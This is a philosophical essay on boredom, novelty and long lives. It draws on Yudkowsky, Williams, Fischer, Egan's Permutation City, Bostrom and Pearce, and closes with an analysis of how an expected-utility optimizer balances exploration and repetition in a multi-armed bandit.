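This has to mean more than learning a new fact, because the grass counter learns one every time he finishes a lawn. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky makes fun of a future in which people have used up all the deeper discoveries and are delighted to find that 845 times 109 is 92,105. An insight makes later problems easier, and a deep one helps with many of them. His example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it can learn that a sequence of moves may swap a few pieces and leave the rest almost undisturbed, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but they will learn less from it. They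 will learn less even from a larger cube, with four squares along each edge, than they did from the first.

The grass counter probably learned something in his first few weeks too. He might have found a good way to keep his place, or noticed that he could count a few small squares and multiply. After that, he got a number from each lawn that didn't help him with the next.

By this standard, superficial variety doesn't count. Yudkowsky imagines someone playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, with the pixels a slightly different colour on each attempt. It would still be the same thing over and over. Taylor makes a similar point about Sisyphus, who would be no better off with a different stone each time.

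Yet people also breathe in much the same way all their lives, and it would be odd to call this a defect. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes three levels. The lowest level consists of basic processes such as breathing and cell division, which allow little variety but support everything else. The highest level consists of a person's deepest values and ways of thinking, such as changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. These can stay the same because they leave room for an enormous number of different thoughts. Someone who got tired of evidence and decided to believe whatever they read on an anonymous message board would not be better off. The middle level consists of activities such as games and research projects, where Yudkowsky thinks people should have a steady supply of new things to learn. He calls this mid-level novelty.

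To show the danger of looking at the wrong level, he imagines a conscious version of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Each game seems new to it, because it meets new opponents and has to find new plans. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run. It sees one routine score a position and another rank the possible moves, then sees the program look one move further ahead and call the same routines again. Chess hasn't changed, but the computer now seems to have been doing the same thing all its life.

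Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would make everything boring, because he would know he could solve any new problem just by being intelligent again. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he already knows roughly how learning from evidence works and still enjoys learning. A mind that could edit itself could also exempt its basic routines from boredom, much as people don't get bored with breathing.

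The example has another difficulty. If playing never changes the computer's program, the computer learns nothing from one game that it can use in the next. By Yudkowsky's standard, its games were then repetitive all along, and it was wrong to think otherwise before it saw the code. A human player who improves with practice differs because she does learn from game to game, even though her brain also uses the same basic processes in each one.

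Players don't get bored with jumping in a Mario game, perhaps mainly because they stop noticing the jumps, just as we stop noticing our breathing. A clerk checking invoices has to pay attention to every one, and they bore her. A simpler rule would be that nothing gets boring if we do it only as a means to something else. That would cover breathing, thinking, and the jumps, which players make to get somewhere, but it wouldn't explain the clerk's boredom, since she checks invoices only for her wages.

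### A narrow field that keeps supplying problems

The Busy Beaver problem, a small area of mathematics, shows how much there can be to learn within a very narrow subject. It concerns Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, following a short table of rules. The more states a machine has, the longer its table can be. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The problem is to find the greatest number of steps that a machine with a given number of states can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape.

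The answer is 1 for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three and 107 for four. When Yudkowsky discussed the problem in *Complex Novelty*, mathematicians believed that the answer for five states was 47,176,870, but they had no proof. An online collaboration proved it in 2024, but nobody knows the answer for six states.

No specialist will ever find one method that solves the problem for every size. Somebody with such a method could find out whether any particular machine would ever stop. They would work out the maximum number of steps for machines of that size and run the machine for that long. If it was still going, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop. So whatever method the specialist has mastered must fail at some size, and going further will take a new idea. Such an idea counts as an insight in Yudkowsky's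 sense if it deals with many machines at once.

Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. Finding the answers for larger machines would soon take more time than anyone could have, and he concedes that people may not want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines. An endless supply of problems can also be of little use to a particular person. Yudkowsky thinks people learn most from problems between the trivial and the impossible, and a specialist may find that all the remaining ones are impossible for her.

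Whether her life is repetitive still seems to depend on how we describe it. Her neighbours could truthfully say she has spent forty years trying to find out whether little programs stop. Her colleagues would say she proved that one group of machines never stops because they repeat a pattern, then had to invent a different kind of proof for a group with no obvious pattern. A record of her keystrokes would show her doing the same few things again and again.

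The grass counter, like the mathematician, is doing one thing when described broadly and many tiny things when described in detail, but that doesn't make their lives equal. At the level of activities, the mathematician moves from one kind of proof to another, while the grass counter moves from one lawn to the next and treats them all alike. After ten years, she can solve problems she couldn't have solved at the start, while he can do the same counting as before, perhaps a little faster.

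Rawls has a theory of why people usually prefer lives like hers, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. He thinks people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex those abilities are. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. Rawls thinks this is partly because complex activities satisfy a desire for variety and novelty. He pictures activities in chains, each using all the skills of the one before and some new ones, and expects people to move up whichever chains they choose. Almost any activity can start a chain. Most of us tie our shoelaces the easy way because we have better things to do, but a prisoner with nothing else to do might invent more elaborate ways of doing such chores.

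The grass counter could easily do the same. He might wonder why the shaded lawns are thinner, learn to tell one species of grass from another, and become a botanist without ever leaving the park. He is so strange because he never does any of this. Rawls knows that his principle doesn't fit such a man, and uses him to show that the definition of a person's good would hold even if the principle were false.

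But specialists stop moving up as well. Rawls says that greater skill brings more satisfaction but also takes more strain to acquire, and that a person stops trying to improve when the two balance. A violinist might reach that point at forty and go on playing the same concertos equally well for another thirty years. Rawls would have no reason to criticise her plan of life, but by Yudkowsky's standard much of her playing has become repetitive, and her later career resembles the grass counter's in that respect.

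### Narrow interests in real people

Autistic people often have intense and lasting interests, so studying them is a better way to test whether people with narrow interests lack boredom than imagining grass counters. Dinah Murray, Mike Lesser and Wenn Lawson proposed in 2005 that autism involves monotropism, a tendency to concentrate attention on a few interests at a time. Attention is limited, and most people spread it over several things at once. Someone who puts nearly all of it into one thing may become absorbed and very knowledgeable, but will also find it hard to switch to something else and may miss what is going on around them.

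This theory allows for the person to be bored, since someone absorbed by trains can still find almost everything else tedious. In 2023, Valeria Garau and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure monotropism, and found that people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autistic people tended to score higher than others. People with ADHD often say that they get bored easily, and Danckert and Elpidorou mention several studies in which people with attention problems reported more boredom than usual. Because these are differences between groups, they don't prove that the people with the narrowest attention are the ones who get bored, but they make it hard to treat narrow attention as a sign that someone doesn't get bored.

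Research on wellbeing is also mixed. Rachel Grove and colleagues surveyed nearly 700 autistic adults in 2018, and about two thirds reported a special interest. Many had more than one, so their interests were not as narrow as the stereotype suggests. The researchers linked these interests to greater satisfaction with leisure and social contact, but very intense involvement went with lower wellbeing. The survey can't show which caused which. An all-consuming interest might make someone unhappy, or unhappy people might immerse themselves in an interest for relief. Someone who is satisfied with their leisure can also still be bored for most of the working day.

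Narrow interests may even be one reason some people are bored so often. Like Trudel and colleagues, Danckert and Elpidorou think it plausible that fewer activities engage people who are highly prone to boredom. They also suggest that these people might misjudge how rewarding an activity is or fail to notice their own progress.

If the suggestion is right, two people with equally narrow interests could be bored for very different amounts of time. An entomologist who works in a museum may hardly ever be bored. If she loses that job and has to sell insurance, she may be bored all day, although her interests and her capacity for boredom haven't changed. Similarly, the grass counter would be bored in winter when snow covers the grass.

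A narrow interest can also fade. Parmer imagines a student called Sophie, who falls in love with philosophy after reading Nietzsche and Kierkegaard. She then discovers that the work involves long hours in archives and difficult prose, and that her best arguments will never convince all of her opponents. She stops caring about the subject, and her mind wanders in seminars. Sophie loses interest while she is still learning, because she learns that philosophy isn't what she had thought. So a steady supply of new insights isn't enough to keep a specialist interested.

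### People who happily repeat what works

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had described his own idea of boredom rather than the human one. He said that many people are happy to use the same winning approach for years, as long as it keeps bringing them money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year or a promotion every other year, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn from it.

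Another of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of Mario Kart, a racing game that some people play thousands of times and still enjoy. Other players always need the latest Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. Similarly, bowling is much simpler than handball, but plenty of people love it. The reader thought it would be a waste to give bowlers ever more complicated entertainment that they hadn't asked for. If the future's resources were split equally between the two groups, the bowlers could make their half last much longer, since their pleasures need so little of it.

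Yudkowsky replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day, drive to the same places, and watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. He thought Hanson was looking at their lives from so far away that they seemed more uniform than they were. This is the opposite of the chess computer's mistake, which was to look too closely. Yudkowsky's reply is also a good answer to Taylor, whose comparison of our lives to Sisyphus's depends on seeing both from a distance.

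Many devoted Mario Kart players probably notice small differences that other people miss, or play against friends, who are never entirely predictable. One could also defend Yudkowsky by counting this variety as novelty. But if every small difference counts, the grass counter has plenty of novelty too, because no two lawns are exactly alike.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that most people's lives contain variety, but Hanson was also talking about why they want it. Someone who has pizza on Friday and curry on Saturday isn't doing so to gain insight. Danckert and Elpidorou give the example of someone reading a detective novel on the beach. If she only wants to relax, and the book is relaxing, she is engaged enough not to be bored, whether or not she learns anything. But people in Geana and colleagues' experiment gave up money to spend time on a task with a pattern they could learn. This is evidence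 that people do want to learn, although the other tasks were extremely dull.

Yudkowsky could say that he is mainly describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, so Hanson's examples are irrelevant. He expects people's actual boredom to respond to cruder things, such as how predictable a situation is and how much effort it seems to take. But he also claims that people value a steady supply of new insights for its own sake. The contented people Hanson described, like the other reader's bowlers, are evidence against that claim unless they are learning more than they seem to.

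To find out, researchers could look for Mario Kart players whose times stopped improving years ago and who still race alone on tracks they know by heart. If these players enjoyed the game as much as ever, it would be hard to argue that their enjoyment depended on new insights. It would be less clear what they wanted from their lives as a whole, since they would also have jobs, friends and other games. Someone who goes bowling twice a week for fifty years spends about five thousand evenings at it, with other activities in between. No one has lived long enough to show whether they would still enjoy bowling after five million evenings.

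## Two immortals: one who is bored and one who has removed boredom

Philosophers who want to know what an extremely long life would do to someone have had to borrow from fiction. Their usual example is Elina Makropulos, a singer in a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose story the philosopher Bernard Williams retold in *The Makropulos Case* in 1973. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. She stopped aging at 42 and is now 342. She has become indifferent to everything, including whether she sings or stays silent. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

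Williams thinks that anyone who lived long enough would end up like Elina, not just someone unlucky or badly suited to a long life. He concludes that it is a good thing that people die.

Elina may not be bored in the strict sense, since a bored person badly wants something to do and she hardly seems to want anything. Burn suggested that long deprivation can turn boredom into apathy in animals, and three centuries may have done the same to her. Boredom would have pushed her to look for something else to do, but there was nothing else she cared to do.

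### A character that runs out

Williams starts by distinguishing two sorts of desire. We have some desires only on the assumption that we will be alive anyway, such as wanting a good dinner on Friday. Others, which he calls categorical desires, give us a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He argues that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still me and the life suits the aims I have now.

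Elina meets the first condition. She has gathered memories and adjusted to the fashions of each century, but her character has stayed much the same. This ruins her, because only certain kinds of events can matter to a person of a given character, and after three centuries all of them have happened to her.

If her character had changed instead, and the singer had become an explorer and later a mathematician, she might never have run out of things to do. But if the young singer doesn't care about mathematics, and will no longer care about music once she is a mathematician, it isn't clear why she should drink the elixir, since she has little more reason to look forward to that later life than to a stranger's.

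This half of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. A ten-year-old might be appalled by what she will enjoy at forty, but few people would call growing up a kind of death. If Elina changed slowly, and welcomed each change when it came, she might have good reason to want to live through the next century even though she couldn't foresee what she would care about in the century after that.

Williams also considers a seemingly easy solution, in which Elina keeps her character but loses her boredom. He says we could imagine boredom away if it were only an unpleasant side effect of a long life, but he thinks it is more like a perception of how little one's surroundings have to offer. Just as a listener bored by a string quartet may be missing most of what is in it, someone who isn't bored may have failed to notice something or reflect on it. Williams adds that one could keep an immortal content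 at every moment by removing whatever would remind him of other times and possibilities.

Henry Molaison, rereading his magazines, fits this description well. But a mind could also notice everything there was to notice, know that today was just like the last hundred thousand days, and not be bothered. Williams would have to say that it was responding wrongly to what it knew. No test of memory or attention could settle that claim, because it is about what deserves a response.

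### Pleasures that come back

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994). He accepts that there are some pleasures we don't want to repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can overcome her fear of heights has no need to do it again. But he thinks food, sex, music and great paintings are repeatable pleasures if we space them out and mix them with others. A person who wouldn't want the same dinner six times a day may still want it again next month. Higgs and colleagues' experiment on second lunches fits this, since people's liking for the food they had just eaten fell only briefly.

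Williams could accept all this and still ask for a reason to go on living. A woman may look forward to Friday's dinner only because she expects to be alive on Friday. Fischer's argument depends on such pleasures together giving people a reason to go on living. They seem to do so for many old people, who have no major project left but don't want to die soon.

People also care about more than their own pleasures. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, distinguish the desire to eat a warm chocolate chip cookie from the desire for one's child to enjoy it. An immortal who had lost her taste for cookies could still want her children to enjoy them, and there would always be more children.

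1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes two other replies. One is that a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works might never finish. The other is that people might eventually forget they had satisfied a desire, and enjoy satisfying it again. An immortal who forgets in this way is a little like Molaison, and Williams would object that she stays content only because she has lost track of her own life. He also had doubts about the scientist, because inquiry is fulfilling for people who do other things as well, and he saw no reason to expect it to stay fulfilling for someone who could do nothing else.

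Williams thinks an eternal life would need something that made boredom unthinkable. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's reply that nobody demands this of an ordinary life. A life with some dull afternoons can still be well worth living, and it is hard to see why an endless one should have to meet a higher standard.

In a later reply that keeps part of Williams's conclusion, the philosopher A. G. Gorman argues that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. Losing that bet would be far worse for someone who could never die than for Elina, who could refuse the next dose.

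### Peer and his timer

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) describes an immortal who doesn't have to rely on his existing psychology, because he can rewrite it. Peer is a Copy, a person who exists only as software. He spends his days at a lathe in a simulated workshop and has made 162,329 table legs, which would take about 44 years at ten a day. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand.

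He probably won't get there. Every few decades, at random, a program called his exoself replaces his vocation with another. The exoself runs outside his conscious mind and can change what he wants. Before he took up woodwork, Peer read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved new results in group theory. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before that he studied the human brain for 67 years. He found each of these completely absorbing. He has told the exoself to leave only a few things alone, including his interest in Kate, another Copy, though he hasn't seen her for almost a decade.

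Peer never feels bored and never stays with one thing forever, because a clock and a random choice make him change activities, which is part of what boredom does. If a mind like his is possible, the fixation claim is false. The mechanism is very simple, but it is a poor form of functional boredom because it never checks whether Peer is still getting anything out of what he does. It left him at the lathe long after he had learned to make table legs, and it could just as easily have ended his study of the brain a week before he understood it.

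Kate says Peer's work "would bore the stupidest factory robot to death", and asks why he can't let himself get bored and then move on. Peer thinks this sounds quaint. He points out that she is usually dissatisfied and occasionally spends a decade or two in aimless depression. She could edit that away, so her dissatisfaction is as much a choice as his contentment. This is a fair reply to anyone who regards boredom as natural and Peer's contentment as artificial. Kate's boredom does at least respond to what she is doing, but her decades of depression suggest that it doesn't reliably lead her to something better.

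Kate also wants Peer to choose his vocations more carefully, and predicts that he will eventually repeat himself. Peer answers that a narrower range would make him repeat himself sooner. Both are right if the exoself draws from a fixed list. With a million equally likely vocations, the first repeat would come after about 1,250 draws on average, or 63,000 years at fifty years each. With a thousand, it would come after about 40 draws, or 2,000 years. Peer asks how he could improve on his scheme. The exoself could cross off each vocation once he had done it, and then even the list of a thousand would last 50,000 years without a repeat.

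The list would have to keep growing for Peer to go on forever, and so would Peer. A mind that can store *n* bits of information has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it stays the same size, it must eventually repeat one. Peer once told Kate that if he ever ran out of ideas, he could spend a century contemplating the number one, then a century on the number two, and so on, enlarging his mind whenever the numbers no longer fit. He was joking, but he also meant it as a proof that he could go on forever even in the worst case.

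### Whether there is enough to learn

Yudkowsky wrote *Complex Novelty* partly as an answer to this chapter, which he finds horrifying. He says he might carve one table leg if he learned something from it. But Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky argues that a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time. He thinks Peer might as well have modified himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow having endless orgasms.

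Yudkowsky reads the passage as describing someone who has done some mathematics, written some operas, solved consciousness and found nothing better left to do than table legs. One reader objected that Peer hadn't run out of anything, and that the exoself happened to pick woodwork after several harder subjects. The novel supports this reader, since the exoself chooses at random. But Peer does believe he would soon repeat himself if he kept to worthwhile subjects, and Yudkowsky sets out to refute that belief.

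His argument begins with the difficulty that nobody can have the same insight twice, so an intelligent mind, which learns faster, should run out of fun sooner. If so, Peer's best plan would be to make himself so stupid that every table leg was a new challenge.

Yudkowsky replies that intelligence also gives a mind new problems to work on. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the Rubik's Cube because it can't understand the cube. As a mind learns, impossible problems become very hard ones. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes its moves.

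A mind with room for *N* bits can represent 2ᴺ different problems, so each extra bit doubles the number. Most are too easy, too hard or too similar to others. But Yudkowsky thinks that even if the number of worthwhile ones grew only as fast as *N*², there would be far more than anyone could get through before moving on to a higher level of intelligence.

The growth rate alone doesn't establish this. If the number of lessons grows as *N*², a mind that doubles in size has four times as many to learn. If it also learns four times as fast, the supply lasts as long as before, and if it learns eight times as fast, the supply lasts half as long. Yudkowsky himself says that smarter minds learn faster, but not how much faster. Chimpanzees and humans are only two cases, too few to fit a curve with much confidence.

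He has a better argument for a long supply of interests than for an endless one. He asks how long it would take to learn everything that people have ever discovered, including every original story and game, counting each lesson only once. It would take much longer than a lifetime, which is a good reason not to expect people to run out of interests by age ninety, or perhaps even by nine thousand.

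New kinds of problem would never run out only if minds kept growing and there were no limit to what a larger mind could understand. Yudkowsky believes there is no such limit, but leaves the subject for another time. One reader thought there was, because a mind that can design a general-purpose computer can in principle understand any kind of problem. Truly new kinds might then run out within a few million years, or even a few thousand. But a mind could follow every step of a solution without understanding it, just as a clerk could carry out a computer's instructions on paper with no idea what they were for. The reader later conceded that adding new parts to a brain might open up new kinds of problem.

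Other people's discoveries could also use up the supply of problems. Another reader imagined a future in which people could copy an insight from one brain to another. Anyone who wanted to work something out for themselves would have to find an unsolved problem or pretend the answer wasn't available. There might not be enough natural problems for everyone, and this reader couldn't see why solving yet another arbitrary mathematical puzzle was better than making another table leg.

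### From uncomputable numbers to endless insight

Yudkowsky comes closest to a proof with the Busy Beaver problem, which no single method can solve for machines of every size. As machines get larger, the greatest number of steps one can take before stopping grows faster than any formula a computer could evaluate. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger machines keep behaving in new and interesting ways, so that in infinite time one could have an endless series of deep insights that no summary would cover.

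The Busy Beaver problem certainly offers more to learn than Peer's plan to contemplate the numbers in order. Each number is new to him, but one rule produces them all, and once he knows it he has little left to learn. Turing's proof rules out any such rule for the Busy Beaver, so anyone who keeps working through the problem will sometimes need a new idea.

But that something need not be an insight. No rule can sum up an endless series of coin tosses either, and each toss gives new information. Watching them would still be a terrible way to spend eternity, because no toss helps with the next, whereas one of Yudkowsky's deep insights would help with later problems. Uncomputability guarantees that new facts will never run out, but it doesn't determine how many problems each fact will help to solve.

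In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with 7,910 states that, on standard assumptions, never stops, although nobody can prove this from the usual axioms of mathematics. Other researchers have since found much smaller examples. To settle such a case, someone has to adopt a new axiom. That axiom could just state that the machine never stops, but a better one might settle many machines at once and change how people think about the subject. The proof doesn't guarantee that mathematicians will keep finding axioms of the better kind.

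Time is less of an obstacle than it seems. When Yudkowsky wrote, people already knew of a six-state machine that stopped only after a number of steps with 2,880 digits. Nobody could watch it run that long, but mathematicians had found shortcuts that predicted what it would do, and finding them was the interesting part. It is harder to say who would want to do this forever. One reader asked about people who hate mathematics, and wondered whether a golfer's ideal future would be a game with the holes placed at astronomical distances.

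### In defence of the table legs

Several readers of *Complex Novelty* thought Peer's life was fine. One said that if Peer has wired himself to get the greatest satisfaction from carving, he gets it, and no alternative Yudkowsky could offer would be more meaningful. This assumes that satisfaction is all that matters, which Yudkowsky denies.

Other readers denied that Peer had stopped learning. They said he might find something unexpected crawling in the wood of the 89,402nd leg and have to revise his whole theory of table legs. One of them supported this with probability theory. Suppose Peer thinks it equally likely that 1% or 3% of his timber is flawed. He expects a flaw 2% of the time. If he finds one, the higher figure becomes three times as likely as the lower, and his estimate rises to 2.5%. As long as he is uncertain about something that affects what he sees, he can learn something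 from each leg.

The next leg won't teach him much. If he starts with no idea how common flaws are and updates his estimate by the usual rule, a flaw in that leg will change the estimate by at most about one part in 162,000. According to one reply, a digital mind stores its estimates to a limited number of decimal places, so rounding would eventually erase even these tiny changes.

Another reader proposed that Peer was trying to make a perfect leg. He could always look for smaller defects in the grain and could never be sure the next leg would be as good as the last, which would make him more like a violinist than like Rawls's grass counter. But Egan's Peer talks about the wood and about reaching two hundred thousand, and gives no sign that his legs are getting better.

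The most ambitious defence came from a reader who had taken Peer's name. This reader argued that Peer believes he has unlimited time and computing power, and that an experience has no value if someone has already had exactly the same one. It then makes sense for him to pick vocations, such as making table legs, at random from everything that could possibly be enjoyable, because he will eventually get round to all of them. The reader agreed that the plan is a bad one without those beliefs. Someone with only a thousand years would be giving up a large part of that time.

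Some readers thought that Yudkowsky's standard for ordinary pleasures was too high. One knew a professor of mathematics who had made many archery bows and still enjoyed making them. Another couldn't picture a utopia where nobody whittled, and thought that anyone with infinite time would spend a lot of it on things that weren't new. This reader was disturbed, though, that Peer had altered himself to want to carve. The professor came to like making bows by making them, and could presumably lose interest if it stopped being worth the trouble, whereas nothing that happens while Peer is at the lathe could make him lose interest.

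### A dull life that feels wonderful

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a society that could offer everyone Peer's contentment. Machines do everything better than people can, so nobody's efforts are needed for anything. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that this goes well beyond the end of paid work. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains.

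Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life. A society that could edit people's brains could easily remove the feeling. But the Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia* quotes him as saying that this would have an ethical downside, because our attitudes should ideally match reality. By that standard, a man fascinated by a blank wall is making a kind of mistake, even if he enjoys it.

This is close to Williams's idea that boredom is like a perception, and it raises the same difficulty. We need a way to tell that a life is boring without asking whether it bores anyone. One candidate is Yudkowsky's standard, that a life is boring when the person has stopped learning from it. By that standard, Peer's years of group theory would be interesting and most of his years at the lathe would not. But most of Fischer's repeatable pleasures would be boring too. The standard also implies that people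 who still love their favourite supper after forty years have the wrong attitude to it, and most of us would rather give up the standard than accept that.

Bostrom is also less hopeful than Yudkowsky about the supply of interesting things. He expects that if people had already had all the important ideas, each further year of life would soon become less interesting than the one before. He thinks things may be most interesting around the time machines overtake human intelligence. People in his utopia could still take up challenges machines designed for them. Hammerton reports that Bostrom is optimistic about their lives overall, since intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of purpose.

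If some of them ran out of interesting things to do, their boredom would be accurate but useless. Elpidorou compared boredom to pain because both get people to escape from something harmful. These people would have nowhere to escape to, so keeping them bored would be like refusing painkillers to someone whose injury can't be treated. Bostrom's ideal still gives a reason to keep the feeling, but that reason would have to be strong to justify centuries of boredom.

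### Less good instead of bad

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce proposes abolishing boredom, along with every other kind of suffering. He thinks that genetic engineering will eventually let people be happy all their lives. At present, he says, the brain pushes our moods back down whenever they rise, so most people would sometimes be bored even in the Garden of Eden.

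Some people might choose constant ecstasy, like the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, and Pearce would regard that as a legitimate choice. But he objects to treating the rat as a symbol of his whole proposal. He mainly proposes "gradients of bliss", in which people would always feel wonderful but better at some times than at others. They would still have a reason to do one thing rather than another. He also points out that drugs and moods that raise dopamine tend to make people more active and interested in more things.

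The arithmetic supports Pearce. If an hour of checking invoices feels like −2 to a clerk and an hour of talking to a friend feels like +3, adding 100 to everything makes them 98 and 103. The difference is still 5, so a clerk who picks whichever feels better will still phone her friend. The change does matter when her choices affect how long she lives. Every extra hour is now worth at least 98, so Elina would have taken the elixir if she had felt like that.

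A clerk who always moves to whatever feels slightly better can still get stuck, because every small change to her routine might feel a little worse even though a completely different life would suit her much better. *against against boredom* compares human boredom to simulated annealing, a method in which a computer searching for the best solution sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting trapped. Peer's exoself does something similar when it drops him into a new vocation at random. Pearce could get the same result with a functional boredom that isn't unpleasant, in which each activity gradually feels less good as it goes stale, sinking from 98 to 90 until almost anything else is more attractive.

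In *Objections*, Pearce responds to the worry that humanity might get stuck like this, in a state better than the present one but far from the best possible. He takes the worry seriously, but says that even a very imperfect result would be preferable to a world with so much suffering. This is a good answer if the alternative is to leave things as they are, but it is less convincing if people could have the same happiness and a better way of finding out what they were missing.

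Pearce's proposal also meets part of Bostrom's objection. The clerk in his proposal hasn't lost touch with reality as Peer has, because a stale job still feels worse to her than a fresh one. Her feelings can track that difference without ever being negative, just as a thermometer marked in kelvins can distinguish a cold day from a warm one without going below zero. Her attitudes would fail to match reality only if a dull afternoon ought to feel bad, rather than just less good than an interesting one.

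## An optimizer that explores and then repeats

Pearce would keep a mild form of boredom, in which a stale activity feels less good than a fresh one. An expected-utility maximizer might not need even that. If it could still learn everything useful about its world, a capable mind would need neither the unpleasant feeling of boredom nor a liking for novelty.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky describes an optimizer whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its plans may be extremely complicated even though its goal is simple. At first it puts a lot of effort into researching better ways to collect matter from stars and turn it into paperclips, and it always uses the best method it has found so far. As the research brings smaller and smaller improvements, the machine gradually thinks less and produces more, until it does almost nothing except make paperclips in the same way.

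He and Nate Soares later gave a more colourful example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to taste cheesecakes to find it. It spends its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, and never eats exactly the same one twice. Once it no longer expects to find a worthwhile improvement, it turns all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found, and eats that until the end of time.

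Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real machine to want cheesecake, and think its goals would be far messier. They say the example assumes that a recipe stays as tasty as when the eater first tried it, and that the eater doesn't mind repetition.

Before it becomes fixated, the eater spends a million years trying more new things than any human cook ever has, and it would develop any technology that might help. It starts and stops exploring for the same reason, to get as much good cheesecake as possible.

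### What information is worth

Many people find it hard to believe that a mind could explore so thoroughly without enjoying it. They doubt that a machine without curiosity would ever look into anything that had no obvious use. Someone might dig up an odd patch of soil just because they wonder about it, and find buried treasure, while a machine that counted only the benefits it could foresee would leave it alone.

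Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machine could learn from cases like this one. It would notice that people who investigate odd things sometimes find something valuable, and it could estimate how often. Suppose one patch of discoloured soil in a thousand hides something worth £5,000. Digging up a patch is then worth £5 on average, so the machine should dig whenever digging costs less than that. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom but dig up discoloured soil only when digging was cheap, and it could adjust both policies as results came in.

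Human curiosity also misses a lot that is useful. Students are often bored by the physics of lightning, though it is much more useful than stories about Thor. A machine that estimated the value of information well could avoid such mistakes, and it wouldn't spend hours on puzzle games. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding a love of discovery to such a machine with taking a drug that makes you delighted whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and you might keep opening the door instead of getting into the car.

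*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a post on LessWrong, separates curiosity as a pleasure that people value for itself, as a drive that evolution gave them, and as a set of useful behaviours, such as paying attention to surprises until they make sense. People who insist that an intelligent machine must be curious may be conflating these. A capable machine needs the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it needs the drive or will care about the pleasure.

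An agent can likewise have functional boredom without the feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players without feeling anything about winning. This is only modest evidence, because Stockfish never has to decide whether to stop playing chess.

### How long to look before settling

In the textbook version of the problem, an agent faces a row of levers that give rewards and has too little time to pull them all. A simple example with made-up rewards shows how much an optimizer would explore. Each lever's reward is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1 point, and it never changes, so one pull is enough to learn it. The agent has *T* pulls and wants as many points as possible.

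Suppose it tries *m* different levers and then repeats the best of them. Each trial yields half a point on average, so the trials yield *m*/2. The best of two levers pays 2/3 on average, the best of nine pays 9/10, and the best of *m* pays *m*/(*m* + 1). The agent collects this amount on each of its remaining *T* − *m* pulls. Its average total is therefore

*m*/2 + (*T* − *m*) × *m*/(*m* + 1).

This is greatest when *m* is close to √(2(*T* + 1)) − 1. With 100 pulls, the agent should try about 13 levers, which gives it about 87 points. It would get only 50 by sticking with the first lever it pulled or by pulling a new one every time. With 10,000 pulls, it should try about 140 levers. That is more than ten times as many, but exploring takes up only 1.4% of its time, down from 13%. With a trillion pulls, it would try about 1.4 million levers and spend more than 99.999% of its time on one of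 them.

The agent can do slightly better by deciding after each trial whether to make another. Suppose its best lever so far gives 0.9 points. A new lever gives 0.5 on average, so trying one loses an average of 0.4 points on that pull. There is a 10% chance that the new lever is better, and if it is, it will be better by 0.05 on average. The trial therefore adds an average of 0.005 points to each later pull, and is worth making only if more than 80 pulls will follow.

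If the agent has *n* pulls left, it should settle once its best lever pays at least √*n*/(√*n* + 1). That threshold is about 0.99 with 10,000 pulls left, 0.91 with 100 left, and two thirds with four left. Yudkowsky wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition as they get older because they too have less time left to use what they discover.

Once this agent had settled on a lever, restlessness would only hurt it. If it got tired of a lever that gave 0.9 points and tried a new one near the end, it would lose 0.4 points on average and have too few pulls left to make up the loss. So the competence claim is false for this small world, unless "boredom" just means the calculation.

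An agent can also fail by exploring too much. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) studied how Thompson sampling, a popular method, handles levers like these. The agent randomly guesses how many points each lever gives, consistent with what it has seen so far, and pulls the lever with the highest guess. If the supply of levers is unlimited, some untried lever always has the highest guess, so the agent never pulls the same one twice and averages half a point forever.

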